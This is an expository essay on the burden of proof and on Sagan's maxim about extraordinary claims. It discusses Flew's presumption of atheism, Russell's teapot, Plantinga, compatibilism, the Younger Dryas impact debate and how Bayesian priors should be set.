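The same calculation shows which arguments from ignorance are good. If the maker of NoMoreBugs has run no tests, finding no evidence of harm is just as probable whether the pesticide is harmful or safe, so the odds don't change. A biologist who assumes that a newly discovered species uses DNA, because nothing suggests otherwise, is relying on the many species that biologists have already examined. Senator Joseph McCarthy once accused someone of Communist sympathies on the ground that there was "nothing in the files to disprove Communist connections". Files seldom contain such a disproof even for people who have no such connections, so the lack of one was not evidence against the accused. Pigliucci and Boudry reach a similar verdict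 for a different reason, the serious harm a false accusation does, but concede that McCarthy might have weighed the consequences differently.

### Sceptics who say "disproved"

Truzzi complained in Zetetic Scholar (1987) that many critics of the paranormal call themselves sceptics while making claims of their own. He argued that a true sceptic says a claim is "not proved" and does not have to prove anything. A critic who says that it is disproved, or that a particular error produced the result, has made a claim and must support it. Some of these claims are themselves extraordinary. Truzzi mentions critics who explained a UFO as a giant plasma, and others who supposed that the subject of a telepathy experiment had picked up cues through abnormally sharp hearing.

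Truzzi mainly objected to the argument that because a subject could have cheated, the subject did cheat. He accepted that an opportunity to cheat makes an experiment much weaker evidence, and that a subject with a record of cheating probably cheated again. But a weaker experiment is not a disproof. Suppose that a result would be certain if telepathy were real and would otherwise happen by chance one time in 100, giving a likelihood ratio of 100. A critic then discovers that the subject could have seen the cards, and estimates a 10 per cent chance that the subject looked and got the result that way. Without telepathy, the probability of the result rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 9. The result still slightly favours telepathy, so a critic who thinks telepathy is false must rely on its low prior odds or on other evidence.

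Sceptics have ignored this advice and been embarrassed. On 5 March 2004 the crew of a Mexican military aircraft recorded strange lights over Campeche. Commentators confidently explained them as meteor fragments, electrical flares in the atmosphere, sparks of plasma or weather balloons. Pigliucci, who tells the story in an essay on Truzzi, says all these explanations were wrong. The sceptic Robert Sheaffer traced the lights to flares burning at a group of oil wells.

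Pigliucci agrees with Truzzi that critics who offer explanations must give evidence for them, but disagrees that a sceptic must otherwise stay neutral. It is reasonable to be neutral about whether the number of stars visible from Rome on a given night is even or odd, but foolish to be neutral about whether quantum mechanics makes reliable predictions. A sceptic can therefore say that a new report of telepathy is very probably mistaken without knowing what went wrong. This claim is stronger than "not proved" and also needs support, but the background knowledge that makes telepathy improbable can provide it.

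Believers often ask sceptics to explain every case. If a sceptic explains nine sightings, the believer brings a tenth. Pigliucci and Boudry call this a "mug's game", since even committed sceptics admit that they can't identify the cause of a small share of UFO reports, at most 10 per cent. They suggest sceptics can point out that investigators have limited time and money, that evidence is often lost, as it is for the origin of life, and that successful sciences always have unsolved puzzles. They take the last point from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who thought that puzzles threaten an accepted theory only when they become numerous and widespread. We would expect some sightings to remain unexplained even if no aliens had ever come, because many reports contain too little information to identify the cause.

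Whately noticed a similar imbalance from the believer's side. In his account, people brought up as Christians often don't ask why they should believe until they hear an objection, and then suppose they must answer every objection or give up the faith. He quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to a plenum (space completely filled with matter) and objections to a vacuum, "but one of them must be true".

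Sometimes the sceptic needs only a possible explanation. Creationists argue that certain biological systems are too intricate to have evolved. A biologist who describes one workable route has answered that claim, even without showing that evolution took it. Pigliucci and Boudry report that creationists then demanded the actual history, which is a different and much harder request. The commentators on Campeche, by contrast, had said what the lights were, so they needed more than a possible explanation.

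### Arguing about the burden instead of the question

Some philosophers think disputes over the burden of proof mostly help people avoid giving arguments. According to *Burden Of Proof*, one reason people avoid them is that arguing for a claim makes it look open to doubt, so each side would rather seem not to need an argument. In another French debate, the parapsychologist Yves Lignon announced that he had a file of experiments showing paranormal phenomena were real, and told his opponent to say where he had gone wrong. Lignon treated the disputed result as settled, which left all the work to his opponent.

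Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, gave the name "burden-tennis" to the practice of repeatedly making claims about who has to prove what. Jerry Fodor's book defended the broadly commonsense view that beliefs and desires are real states that cause what people do. Dennett thought Fodor kept making such claims because he knew his arguments could not flatly disprove the opposing views. He complained that Fodor mostly played against an imaginary Granny or Aunty whose objections suited his replies.

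In his 1971 article "Why Not Skepticism?", the American philosopher Keith Lehrer asked whether people who claim to know things must first refute the sceptic who says that nobody knows anything. He thought that questions about the burden of proof should be left to the courts, and that philosophers should reject no hypothesis without an argument against it. Cargile's *On the Burden of Proof* explains that in court a judge can assign the burden. But the philosophy blogger at Branemrys argues in a 2010 post, *Burden of Proof*, that without a judge the expression is only a figure of speech, and that people who want a rule have to agree on one.

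These criticisms apply to Lignon, who appealed to the burden of proof instead of giving an argument. They apply less to a sceptic who asks the woman what she saw, where she was standing and whether anyone filmed it, because her answers would be evidence about the levitation.

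## Default positions about God, matter and free will

The woman and the sceptic disagree about an event that a camera could have filmed, but people may agree about everything a camera could film and still disagree about whether God exists, whether matter exists outside minds or whether anyone acts freely. Since no observation is likely to settle these metaphysical disputes, it matters a great deal which view is the default if nobody proves anything.

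A view should be the default only if people who don't already hold it have a reason to treat it as one. Otherwise, making it the default begs the question, as Tom did when he vouched for his own honesty. A view that doesn't meet this condition may still be true, but its supporters have to argue for it like everyone else.

### Flew's presumption of atheism

The best-known proposal of this kind is in *The Presumption of Atheism* (1972), where the English philosopher Antony Flew argued that debate about God should start from atheism and that the burden of proof lies on the theist. But he gave "atheist" an unusual meaning. Most people use the word for someone who says there is no God, a view Flew called positive atheism. He used it for anyone who is "simply not a theist", reading the "a" as in "amoral", and called this negative atheism.

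Flew expected readers to ask why he argued for a presumption of atheism rather than agnosticism. He answered that an agnostic has already accepted that the idea of God makes sense and merely doesn't know whether anything fits it, while a negative atheist hasn't granted even that. The theist therefore has to explain and defend a concept of God before giving reasons to think that such a being exists. People arguing about the Loch Ness Monster can skip the first step because they know roughly what they would be looking for. Flew thought that theologians had skipped it without that excuse. They say, for instance, that creatures depend completely on a flawless Creator and yet are to blame for their own sins. Flew wanted them to show that these ideas are consistent before taking the Creator's existence for granted.

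Flew modelled his proposal on the presumption of innocence. A prosecutor has to give sufficient reason to convict, but not a logical proof, and Flew asked no more of the theist. Courts that presume innocence still convict most defendants. George Joseph Smith's conviction for murder didn't show that the court was wrong to presume him innocent at the start, and likewise a successful proof of God would not show that the debate had started in the wrong place. Flew therefore called the presumption "procedural and not substantive", meaning that it sets the starting point of the debate without assuming the outcome.

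Flew's best evidence for this is that Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, worked in a similar way. Before giving his five proofs of God, Aquinas stated the objection that natural causes and human will can account for everything we observe, so nobody needs to suppose that God exists. He intended to refute this objection.

Flew admitted that the presumption of innocence doesn't justify itself. A presumption is a policy, and people should judge it by how well it serves their aims. Someone who cared more about punishing the guilty than about sparing the innocent would be rational to presume guilt. In an inquiry about God, Flew said, the aim is knowledge, and a person who happens to be right without good grounds doesn't have knowledge. Until somebody produces grounds for believing in God, the only reasonable positions are negative atheism and agnosticism. A theist who wants knowledge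 has reason to agree.

### Whether the presumption is neutral

What Flew said about grounds applies equally to the claim that there is no God. The philosopher Donald Evans made this point in a reply printed alongside Flew's article, and Odoj (2014) develops it in *Is "The Presumption of Atheism" in Fact a Neutral Procedure?* Flew describes the theist's obligations in detail but never mentions any for the positive atheist. Odoj suspects this is because Flew thought, without saying so, that mistakenly believing in God is worse than mistakenly denying God.

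If so, the burden is prudential, like the handyman's, and someone afraid of hell could decide that wrongly denying God is the worse mistake and put the burden on the positive atheist. Flew rejected that appeal to consequences, because countless possible religions could make the same promises and threats, and fear gives no reason to choose one of them. But wanting knowledge doesn't make either mistake worse than the other.

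Odoj suspects that Flew concentrated on theists only because he imagined them opening the debate, though Flew did not write this. If so, the same argument would put the burden of proof on positive atheists whenever they opened it, and the neutral starting point would be suspended judgement, with neither side entitled to its conclusion.

Flew's critics also say that his argument depends mostly on his definition of atheism as the lack of belief in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) argues that philosophers should keep "atheism" for the claim that God does not exist, since that is the direct "no" to the question of whether God exists. Flew's definition also has the strange result of counting as atheists people who think that God probably exists but stop short of believing it, and some devoted churchgoers who have only middling confidence. Philosophers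 already have the word "nontheist" for everyone who lacks the belief.

With that word in it, Flew's thesis is that nobody should believe in God without sufficient reason. Many theists would agree. A defence of Flew on the website Internet Infidels points out, in reply to one of his critics, that he never argued for a presumption that God doesn't exist. This is correct, so a positive atheist can't cite him as a reason not to argue for that position.

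Suspending judgement can also carry obligations. Aijaz and colleagues note that a person who says it would be wrong to have an opinion has made a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robin Le Poidevin defends such a claim. He argues that we have no firm basis for judging whether theism or atheism is more probable before we look at the evidence, or which of them the total evidence favours. He concludes that we have no firm basis for thinking either is more probable overall, and that neither is known to be true.

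The encyclopedia replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because atheism includes many views, and one of them might be easier to compare with theism than atheism as a whole is. Take reductive physicalism, roughly the view that everything is ultimately physical. Suppose we could be sure that theism started out at most 10 times as probable as physicalism, and that the total evidence was at least 1,000 times as probable under physicalism as under theism. The odds of theism against physicalism would then be at most 10 to 1,000, or 1 to 100, so theism would have a probability below 1 per cent, even if nobody could say how well atheism in general explained the evidence. The figures are invented, and a theist would dispute them, but they show that agnosticism doesn't follow automatically when theism is too hard to compare with atheism in general.

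### Russell's teapot and Scriven's stronger claim

Twenty years before Flew, Bertrand Russell complained that many religious people expect sceptics to disprove accepted dogmas, when believers ought to prove them. In *Is There a God?*, Russell (1952) imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small to see through any telescope, orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but if he added that nobody should therefore presume to doubt it, people would rightly think he was "talking nonsense".

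Anyone who defended the teapot that way would be arguing from ignorance, like the pesticide manufacturer, and a believer can see this as easily as an atheist. Russell made a stronger claim in a letter printed in 1969 and reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*. He wrote that nobody thinks the teapot likely enough to matter in practice, and added, "I think the Christian God just as unlikely."

Russell's teapot doesn't support his claim that God is just as unlikely. Telescopes that couldn't see the teapot would find nothing whether it was there or not, so their failure doesn't change the odds. People disbelieve in the teapot because they know that teapots come from potteries and that nobody has put one into its supposed orbit. A believer will say that we know nothing comparable about God, who is supposed to explain why there is a universe at all, whereas the teapot explains nothing. Russell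 may be right, but a person who doesn't already think God is that unlikely needs a further argument.

The philosopher Michael Scriven wrote in *Primary Philosophy* (1966), quoted by Dare and Kingsbury, that atheism "is obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence". Unlike Flew, he meant that we should deny that God exists. According to a summary in Queensborough Community College's *Philosophy of Religion*, Scriven thought that agnosticism was not an option when there was no evidence at all. He also held that believers can't rescue defective proofs by combining them, partly because each proof may be about a different being. This is fair if the proofs are invalid, but several pieces of weak evidence for the same being could together give some support for its existence, as several weak searches can count against it.

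In *Why I am an Atheist*, McGinn defends disbelief in God by pointing out that sensible adults aren't agnostic about Santa Claus. But they also know who buys the presents, so their disbelief doesn't rest only on a lack of evidence.

Scriven's rule doesn't hold in general. Someone with no reason to think that a coin will land heads shouldn't conclude that it will land tails. The rule also fails when restricted to claims that something exists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with the example of intelligent life in distant galaxies. We have no good evidence of such life, but, as with gaps in the fossil record, the lack of evidence gives us little reason to conclude that it doesn't exist.

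A God who wanted everyone to know him would probably have left evidence. A theist who believes in such a God therefore has reason to grant a version of Scriven's argument, and must either produce the evidence or explain why it is missing. A theist who believes that God created the universe and takes no further interest in it has no such reason. The encyclopedia classifies this kind of argument as an argument for local atheism, because it counts against one conception of God but not against others.

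### Belief without evidence

Flew and Scriven both assume that a reasonable belief in God needs evidence. In a review of one of Flew's earlier books, the philosopher John Hick objected that a person with persistent and compelling religious experiences doesn't infer that God exists, just as the rest of us don't infer that the visible world exists. Hick argued that such a person can't help believing in God and is rational to believe.

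Flew agreed that a rational belief may still be mistaken. A general whose usually reliable intelligence service reports enemy tanks in a town is right to keep his flank away from them, even if the tanks have already left. Flew also agreed that seeing something for oneself is better than inferring it. A man who catches his wife with a lover no longer needs clues, although everyone else must rely on his testimony. But critics of religious experience doubt that it is a kind of seeing. Flew thought that a believer who knew of this criticism and did not try to answer it could no longer claim to be rational.

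The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave the fullest defence of belief without evidence. Nobody can support every belief with other beliefs, because the chain of support would never end. So some beliefs must be what Plantinga calls properly basic, meaning a person can reasonably hold them without inferring them from anything else. For example, you can reasonably believe you ate breakfast this morning just because you remember it. Plantinga argues that belief in God can be basic in the same way, because people have a natural capacity for it, which he calls the *sensus divinitatis*, or sense of the divine.

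In his 1983 essay "Reason and Belief in God", Plantinga also argued against the traditional rule that only a few kinds of belief can be basic, such as simple logical truths and reports of what one sees. The rule itself is neither of these, and nobody has derived it from such beliefs, so people who hold it are breaking it.

Plantinga himself raised the objection that people could then hold any belief without evidence, and gave the example of Linus in the *Peanuts* comic strip, who expects the Great Pumpkin to appear every Halloween. He replied that rejecting one rule about which beliefs are basic doesn't mean accepting every belief as basic. He thought people should work out a better rule from clear examples, and that Christians could include belief in God among theirs. Non-Christians will start from different examples and may well arrive at a rule that excludes that belief.

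The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an agnostic's answer to the comparison between memory and a sense of the divine. Almost everyone has a memory, it works most of the time, and people can hardly help trusting it. A sense of the divine would work in far fewer people, only occasionally at most, and people could easily resist it. We can also explain belief in God without supposing that people have such a sense.

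Plantinga's argument might show that a believer does nothing wrong by believing, but it gives an outsider no reason to agree. In the terms of Aijaz and colleagues, the believer may have met the attitudinal burden by having adequate grounds, and still have no evidence to offer in a discussion. The woman at the prayer meeting is in much the same position, because even if she did see the man rise, the sceptic has only her testimony.

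Lorkowski (2021), in *The Burden of Proof*, proposes deciding who has the burden by asking what an idealised third party would say, and concludes that it falls on people who believe in the supernatural. They claim the existence of something that people can't normally observe, that scholars don't agree exists, and that is very unlike the things both sides accept. These are good reasons for an outsider to ask the believer for evidence. An outsider who wants to conclude that the being doesn't exist must also decide how improbable its unfamiliarity makes it.

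### Berkeley, Reid and the existence of matter

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley held that tables and trees exist only as ideas in minds, and denied that matter exists apart from minds. In his *Three Dialogues* (1713), Hylas defends the existence of matter against Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, and each treats his own view as the default. In the passage that Dare and Kingsbury quote, Hylas can no longer give any good reason for believing in matter, but says that while there is "no absurdity" in supposing it exists, he will go on believing in it until Philonous gives reasons against it. Philonous answers that the proof "should lie on him who has the affirmative".

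Philonous has no reason to grant what Hylas asks. A world of minds and ideas needn't be absurd either, so Hylas's rule would let both of them keep their opinions forever. The rule Philonous prefers is enough to answer Hylas, who has admitted that he has no reasons to believe in matter, but it doesn't prove that matter does not exist. Berkeley also made an affirmative claim, that God perceives the things no human being is perceiving, and by the same rule Hylas can ask for proof of it.

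Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, answered such doubts by appealing to common sense. He said some principles need no proof because everyone with ordinary understanding accepts them, and people "consider a man a lunatic" if he denies them. Dare and Kingsbury take this as another claim that a position is the default. But in a footnote, Aijaz and colleagues suggest that Reid may have regarded common sense as evidence, in which case he was offering a reason to accept these principles.

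The strength of general agreement as a reason depends on what people agree about. Everyone agrees that there are tables, and so did Berkeley, who rejected only the philosophers' theory of what tables are made of, so this agreement doesn't favour Reid's side. Reid had a stronger argument against sceptics who trust reason but not the senses. He asked why anyone should trust one more than the other when the two "came both out of the same shop". A sceptic who offers an argument already relies on reason, and so has some cause to trust the senses too, or at least to explain why reason deserves more trust.

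The philosopher Michael Rescorla thinks that someone who says "I have a physical body" must defend the remark if challenged, and that the challenger must help by saying which premises they would accept. Aijaz and colleagues reply that in an ordinary conversation the challenger is wasting everyone's time, and the speaker needn't defend the remark until the challenger explains the doubt. But they accept that the speaker's burden might be substantial in a conversation about whether physical bodies exist. So a doctor can take a patient's body for granted, but Hylas can't simply assume that matter exists when he is arguing with Philonous about it.

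### Free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists say people could act freely even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists disagree. William Lycan's *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* (2003) begins with some widespread assumptions, including that free will and determinism appear to conflict and that compatibilists must explain how the two can coexist. Lycan quotes Roderick Chisholm, who thought people themselves, and not just events inside them, cause their actions. Chisholm told philosophers who laughed at this idea that "the joke is entirely on you" unless they could translate a statement such as "Jones killed his uncle" into one about events causing events.

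Lycan puts the burden of proof on incompatibilists. In a passage quoted by Aijaz and colleagues, he says compatibilism is the default "on any topic", and anyone who calls something impossible when it isn't obviously so "owes us an argument". *Prima-facie incompatibilities* (2006), a blog post by someone who attended his class, gives the reasoning. Two statements are incompatible only if the denial of one follows logically from the other. Before anyone has produced such a deduction, any two statements look compatible, so it makes no sense to say that free will and determinism conflict on the face of it.

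One possible case of an action that was both free and determined would prove compatibilism, whereas incompatibilists have to rule out every such case. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) apply this point to a compatibilist proposal that goes back to Hume, on which, roughly, you could have acted otherwise if you would have done so had you chosen to. John Austin and Keith Lehrer found flaws in the versions offered up to the 1960s. Sekatskaya and Schurz point out that refuting some versions does not establish incompatibilism, because another version might succeed.

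But an incompatibilist has no reason to grant Lycan's default as a belief. Compatibilism is also a claim about what is possible, and it can be false even if nobody has found a contradiction in it. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to the cube of another, and the same holds for all higher powers. For more than 350 years nobody could prove this in full, and an exception was not obviously impossible. Anyone who treated an exception as possible by default would have had to believe that one existed, since in arithmetic a possible solution is an actual one. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that there are no exceptions. Mathematicians were right to ask for a proof, but the lack of one was not a reason to think the theorem false.

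Lycan also appeals to common sense, but this doesn't settle who has the burden of proof either. *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism* (2022) accepts his general trust in common sense but argues that it can plausibly put the burden on compatibilists. Accepted opinion among philosophers has also changed, since compatibilism was the received view until fairly recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*. Someone with no view about free will therefore has reason to ask both sides for arguments, and no reason to believe either side before hearing them.

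### Abandoning metaphysical debate

Rhode, in *The Burden of Proof upon Metaphysical Methods*, draws a much more radical conclusion from the burden of proof. An earlier thesis, *Dialogical Empiricism* (2017), argued that philosophers who want to persuade opponents should avoid any premise they could never support if challenged. The book applies this rule to intuitions. If you find it obvious that nobody could be both determined and free, that is a fact about your own thoughts. To draw a conclusion about the world from it, you need a further premise connecting the two, and Rhode holds that no such premise can be supported. Since metaphysicians can hardly do without intuitions, Rhode concludes that they would be prudent to end their debates, from ethics to the philosophy of mathematics.

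This advice is for people who want to persuade an opponent who questions everything. A person can still consider alone whether God exists, and two people who share a premise can still reason from it. An opponent may also ask Rhode to support the claim that thoughts and the world are separated in this way, and by Rhode's own rule, the answer can't rest on intuition.

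## Deciding whether a claim is extraordinary

Sagan held that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but he never defined "extraordinary." Three claims show how much the proposed definitions differ. A collector says she has found a new species of beetle, a farmer in 1800 says a stone fell from the sky, and the woman at the prayer meeting says a man levitated. Nearly everyone would call the beetle claim ordinary and the levitation claim extraordinary. The stone is harder to classify because many scholars in 1800 doubted such reports, but meteorites are now familiar.

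### Four definitions

Laplace called events extraordinary when they belong to "those classes which include a very small number", such as drawing the only black ball from an urn of a million. By that test the farmer's stone was extraordinary in 1800 and would be now, since meteorites land in fields no more often than they did then. The beetle might qualify too, because few beetles a collector picks up belong to an unnamed species. Yet a museum today would accept either after examining the specimen. The levitating man belongs to a class with no confirmed members, which Laplace's definition doesn't distinguish from a class with a few. Deming also objects that scientists don't know what is in the urn, so anyone who calls a class small without data has assumed what they need to show.

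Truzzi separates the rare from the extraordinary. An adult 30 inches tall would amaze most of us, but a scientist knows that such people are possible and would call the case merely abnormal. For Truzzi an event is extraordinary when it is unexpected, and in science current theory sets the expectations. Zoologists expect to find new beetles, so finding one is not extraordinary. Scholars in 1800 knew of nothing above the air for stones to fall from, so the farmer's report was extraordinary until theory changed. The levitation is extraordinary under any physics from 1800 to the present.

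Deming says this definition is no help because "unexpected" describes a feeling, and quotes Truzzi's admission that surprise depends on a person's experience. But Truzzi was writing there about everyday surprise, and he said in the next sentence that it is far easier to judge a claim against existing scientific knowledge. He thought many scientists failed to do this when they found a large unknown ape stranger than telepathy, since zoology could easily absorb another ape but psychology would need major changes to absorb telepathy. By Truzzi's ranking, Sasquatch therefore needs less evidence than telepathy. Even so, a group hunting for Sasquatch wrote to Zetetic Scholar (1978), the journal Truzzi edited, accepting that only a skeleton would satisfy scientists.

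In the same issue, Ron Westrum and Truzzi described an anthropologist who sees a villager holding a coelacanth and thinks only that the man has a fish. An expert on fish who believed the species extinct would be astounded. The judgement depends on what each of them knows, not on their feelings. Novella (2007), a neurologist who writes for sceptics, gives a similar reply in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* to a critic who had said that dry land must be extraordinary to a fish. Novella defines an extraordinary claim as one that established scientific evidence contradicts, so being unfamiliar doesn't make a claim extraordinary.

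Truzzi's definition uses "unexpected" to cover both events that existing theory doesn't address, such as stones falling from the sky in 1800, and events that contradict it, such as an unsupported body failing to fall. Aimé Michel, a French correspondent, pressed this point in a letter to the journal. He asked whether radioactivity had contradicted well-established principles when it was discovered, and whether anyone can tell such a discovery from a mere anomaly in advance.

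Deming could answer Michel with his own definition, which he takes from Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a massive amount of existing evidence supports its exact opposite. Hume's example was a piece of lead that stays in the air when someone lets go of it, which is extraordinary because people have seen lead fall countless times. Nobody has evidence like that against a claim to have found a new beetle. Nobody in 1800 had observations that contradicted the farmer either, because watching stones lie in fields doesn't show that none ever arrives from above. Deming's definition therefore leads to the right response to the farmer's claim, which was to go and look at the stone.

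Under the fourth definition, a claim is extraordinary if its prior probability is low. Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012) expresses this prior as Pr(H | B), the probability of a hypothesis H given the background knowledge B, before considering the new evidence E. The beetle's prior is fairly high. The stone's was low in 1800 but is much higher now because B has changed. The levitation's is very low. This definition mostly agrees with Truzzi's verdicts, but it makes extraordinariness a matter of degree and takes every kind of relevant knowledge into account.

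It also leaves out claims that merely sound strange. In *Carl Sagan was wrong*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Sean McMahon uses the well-known claim that the air you breathe in probably contains a molecule from Julius Caesar's last breath. A breath holds roughly 10²² molecules and the atmosphere roughly 10⁴⁴. If Caesar's breath has since mixed evenly through the air, one molecule in every 10²² came from it, so each breath you take contains about one on average. McMahon concludes, in a passage quoted in *What did Carl Sagan get wrong?*, that claims need extraordinary evidence if they are highly improbable or run against a weight of evidence, but not if they are simply counterintuitive.

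### Novelty and disagreement with consensus

Deming (2016) thinks that scientists misuse Sagan's principle to protect accepted opinion. He argues that a claim doesn't become extraordinary just by being new or by being rejected by most experts. People had seen heavy objects fall millions of times before anyone built an aeroplane, but those objects had no engines or wings, so the observations didn't contradict the claim that a machine could fly. Similarly, he argues that cold fusion, the production of heat by nuclear fusion near room temperature, would be extraordinary only if a very large number of identical experiments had already failed. If an experimenter changes one detail of the apparatus and gets heat, he considers the balance of evidence "one-to-zero in favor".

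This is too strict, and it undermines Hume's example along with the others. Every piece of lead is dropped at a new time and place. The woman can say that nobody has ever watched this man, at this meeting, while these people prayed, and by Deming's rule her report becomes the only relevant observation. So Deming needs to say which differences matter, and he can only judge that from background knowledge. Wings matter because we know that moving air pushes on them, which people could see in birds long before the aeroplane. We have no comparable evidence that prayer affects a man's weight. Physicists know that atomic nuclei repel each other strongly, which counts against cold fusion even in an apparatus that nobody has tried.

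Deming is right, though, that a theory can conflict with majority opinion without conflicting with much evidence. He illustrates this with a dispute in geology.

### The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis

The Younger Dryas was a return to near-glacial cold that began about 12,900 years ago and lasted about 1,200 years. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid striking North America had caused it. Their evidence was a layer of sediment containing glass and carbon spherules, charred material and unusual amounts of iridium, a metal that is more common in meteorites than in Earth's crust. In 2008 Pinter and Ishman called this an "extraordinary claim" that required "extraordinary evidence", and warned that "spectacular stories" would use up scientists' credibility. Deming replied that the evidence was significant and that considering alternative theories is part of science.

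The warning about credibility concerns the harm to scientists if they are wrong, so it could support a prudential burden but has no bearing on whether a comet struck. *Extraordinary claims*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes the general point that important consequences or a need for costly policies don't make a claim extraordinary. An impact breaks no law of nature, and a much larger one left its mark in rocks around the world at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. But large impacts are rare, so the claim that one happened at this particular time needed good evidence.

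The evidence for the impact has not held up well. Two years before Deming's paper, Archaeology's *What Caused the Deep Freeze of the Younger Dryas?* (2014) reported that David Meltzer had checked the dates of 29 sites said to record the impact and found that only three fell at the onset of the cold. A 2023 review by Holliday and colleagues found no consistent set of impact markers, such as shocked minerals, that appeared reproducibly at the onset, according to Nana Yobo, Brandon and colleagues in *Volcanic forcing of global climate cooling at the Younger Dryas onset* (2026). Supporters of the impact replied in *Holliday et al. (2023): Systematic Misrepresentations of Younger Dryas Impact Evidence* (2026) that the reviewers had misrepresented the research they criticised.

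On 11 February 2026 the journal PLOS One retracted two papers by supporters of the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis. One was about sediment from Baffin Bay, between Greenland and Canada. PLOS One's *Retraction* (2026) says that experts identified supposed fragments of impact spherules as foraminifera, tiny sea creatures with shells, and that the recommended method of calibrating the radiocarbon dates put the samples outside the Younger Dryas. The other paper reported shocked quartz, whose crystals carry damage from violent pressure, at three American sites. PLOS One objected that the researchers had not sampled each whole sediment section, so they could not rule out similar spikes at other depths. Eight of the ten authors who answered the editors about Baffin Bay disagreed with the retraction, as did all eight who answered about the quartz. Christopher Moore, the corresponding author of both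 papers, told Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions* that the group remained confident in its data and that the core issue was "procedural".

The iridium evidence is no stronger. Claeys and Goderis, in *Platinum Group Elements Do Not Support a Meteorite Impact*, an abstract for an October 2026 geology meeting, say that several laboratories failed to reproduce the iridium peaks even with samples from the same sections. A platinum spike in Greenland ice remains as evidence, but it does not match the start of the cold. Claeys and Goderis date it slightly after the start, and Nana Yobo and colleagues date it about 50 years before. Nana Yobo and colleagues think that volcanoes set off the cooling. At a site in Florida they found osmium with a volcanic signature at the onset, as others had at two sites in Texas, and ice cores record four major eruptions in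 roughly the century before. *A possible volcanic origin for the Greenland ice core Pt anomaly* ranks two eruptions from that time 16th and 17th among 1,113 for the sulphur they released, each with more than twice the cooling influence of Pinatubo in 1991. Volcanoes may have been only a trigger, since the usual explanation is that meltwater disrupted the circulation of the Atlantic.

Deming therefore overrated the evidence, but the case still supports part of his complaint. Critics damaged the hypothesis by checking dates, repeating measurements and looking at the supposed spherules. A routine claim in geology would have had to survive the same checks, and calling the hypothesis extraordinary in 2008 did not help anyone choose which checks to make.

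### Where the prior should come from

If extraordinary means improbable on background knowledge, the parties need a way to agree on the probability. Sometimes they can calculate it, and Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of genotype frequencies in population genetics, but they expect few such cases in disputes about the paranormal. Where calculation isn't possible, Pigliucci and Boudry take the prior probability from the agreement of relevant experts. For instance, most astronomers think that life on other planets is quite plausible and that a visit to Earth by alien spacecraft is exceedingly improbable. Relying on experts prevents a ufologist from setting a high prior because of the sightings he has read about.

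One objection to relying on experts is that the choice of experts already favours one side, since ufologists, astrologers and acupuncturists each have a consensus of their own. Pigliucci and Boudry reply, as they do about the burden of proof, that ufologists have yet to convince other scientists of their expertise. Geneticists and astronomers accept each other's authority in their own fields, but neither group defers to ufologists. Pigliucci and Boudry deny that this makes truth depend on who is accepted as an expert.

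A ufologist will notice that the experts themselves decide who counts as an expert. Pigliucci and Boudry could answer this objection better by pointing to results that anyone can check. For example, a ufologist can see that astronomers predict eclipses correctly without giving up any belief about aliens. That record is a good reason to trust astronomers about the distances between stars, but a weaker reason to trust them about what another civilisation might be able to build, since nobody has a record of success on that subject. Both questions affect the prior, so a sceptic who cites astronomers should say which one is in dispute.

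The farmer's stone shows another limit of taking the prior from learned opinion. In 1800 a person who did so would have started with a low probability that such a report was true. This was not unreasonable, because a low prior doesn't mean that a claim is false, and in Deming's example someone who has always lived in the tropics would have good reason to doubt that water can turn solid. But some scholars dismissed the reports largely because country people had made them, and experts' agreement is reliable only to the extent that they have been willing to examine the evidence.

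Pigliucci and Boudry suggest in a footnote that when experts have no agreed view, the burden arguably rests on whoever makes a new or interesting claim. This determines who should speak first but not how probable the claim is, and it brings back the rule against newcomers that they wanted to replace.

Arbital disagrees with them and treats consensus as evidence to add after setting the prior. The Alignment Forum version of its entry *Extraordinary claims* gives the example of someone judging whether carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere before looking at any temperature records. The prior should come from how carbon dioxide is known to behave, and many scientists' belief in the warming is evidence to add afterwards. In practice most people can't work out a prior from physics and have to rely on experts, but the distinction helps them avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose experts put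 the odds of a claim at 1 to 1,000 after allowing for a study with a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone who multiplies those odds by 10 for the same study gets 1 to 100, which is ten times too high.

### Why the prior must not be 0 or 1

Pigliucci and Boudry warn against giving a claim a prior probability of 0 or 1. A prior of 0 gives prior odds of 0, which stay at 0 when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. They imagine aliens visiting the headquarters of the United Nations on live television. A person who had given alien visits a tiny probability would have to change their mind, but a person who had given them 0 would have to go on denying them. With a prior of 1, the claim's denial has a probability of 0, so no evidence can lower the claim's probability. If the woman had been certain that she saw a levitation, a film of the whole hall with nobody leaving the floor would not have changed her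 mind.

Very small priors don't have this effect. If someone thinks a claim has one chance in a billion, nine independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, would bring it to about even odds. That's a lot of evidence, but an inquirer could look for it. The sceptic who tells the woman that levitation is impossible has either chosen a prior of 0 or is exaggerating, and should say which. Pigliucci and Boudry allow a prior of exactly 0 only for claims such as logically incoherent ones. They also think some sceptics ought to revise their priors. For example, they think sceptics who reject acupuncture outright may now have enough evidence of a limited effect to reconsider, even if the theory of *qi* behind it is wrong.

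### How the reference class changes the prior

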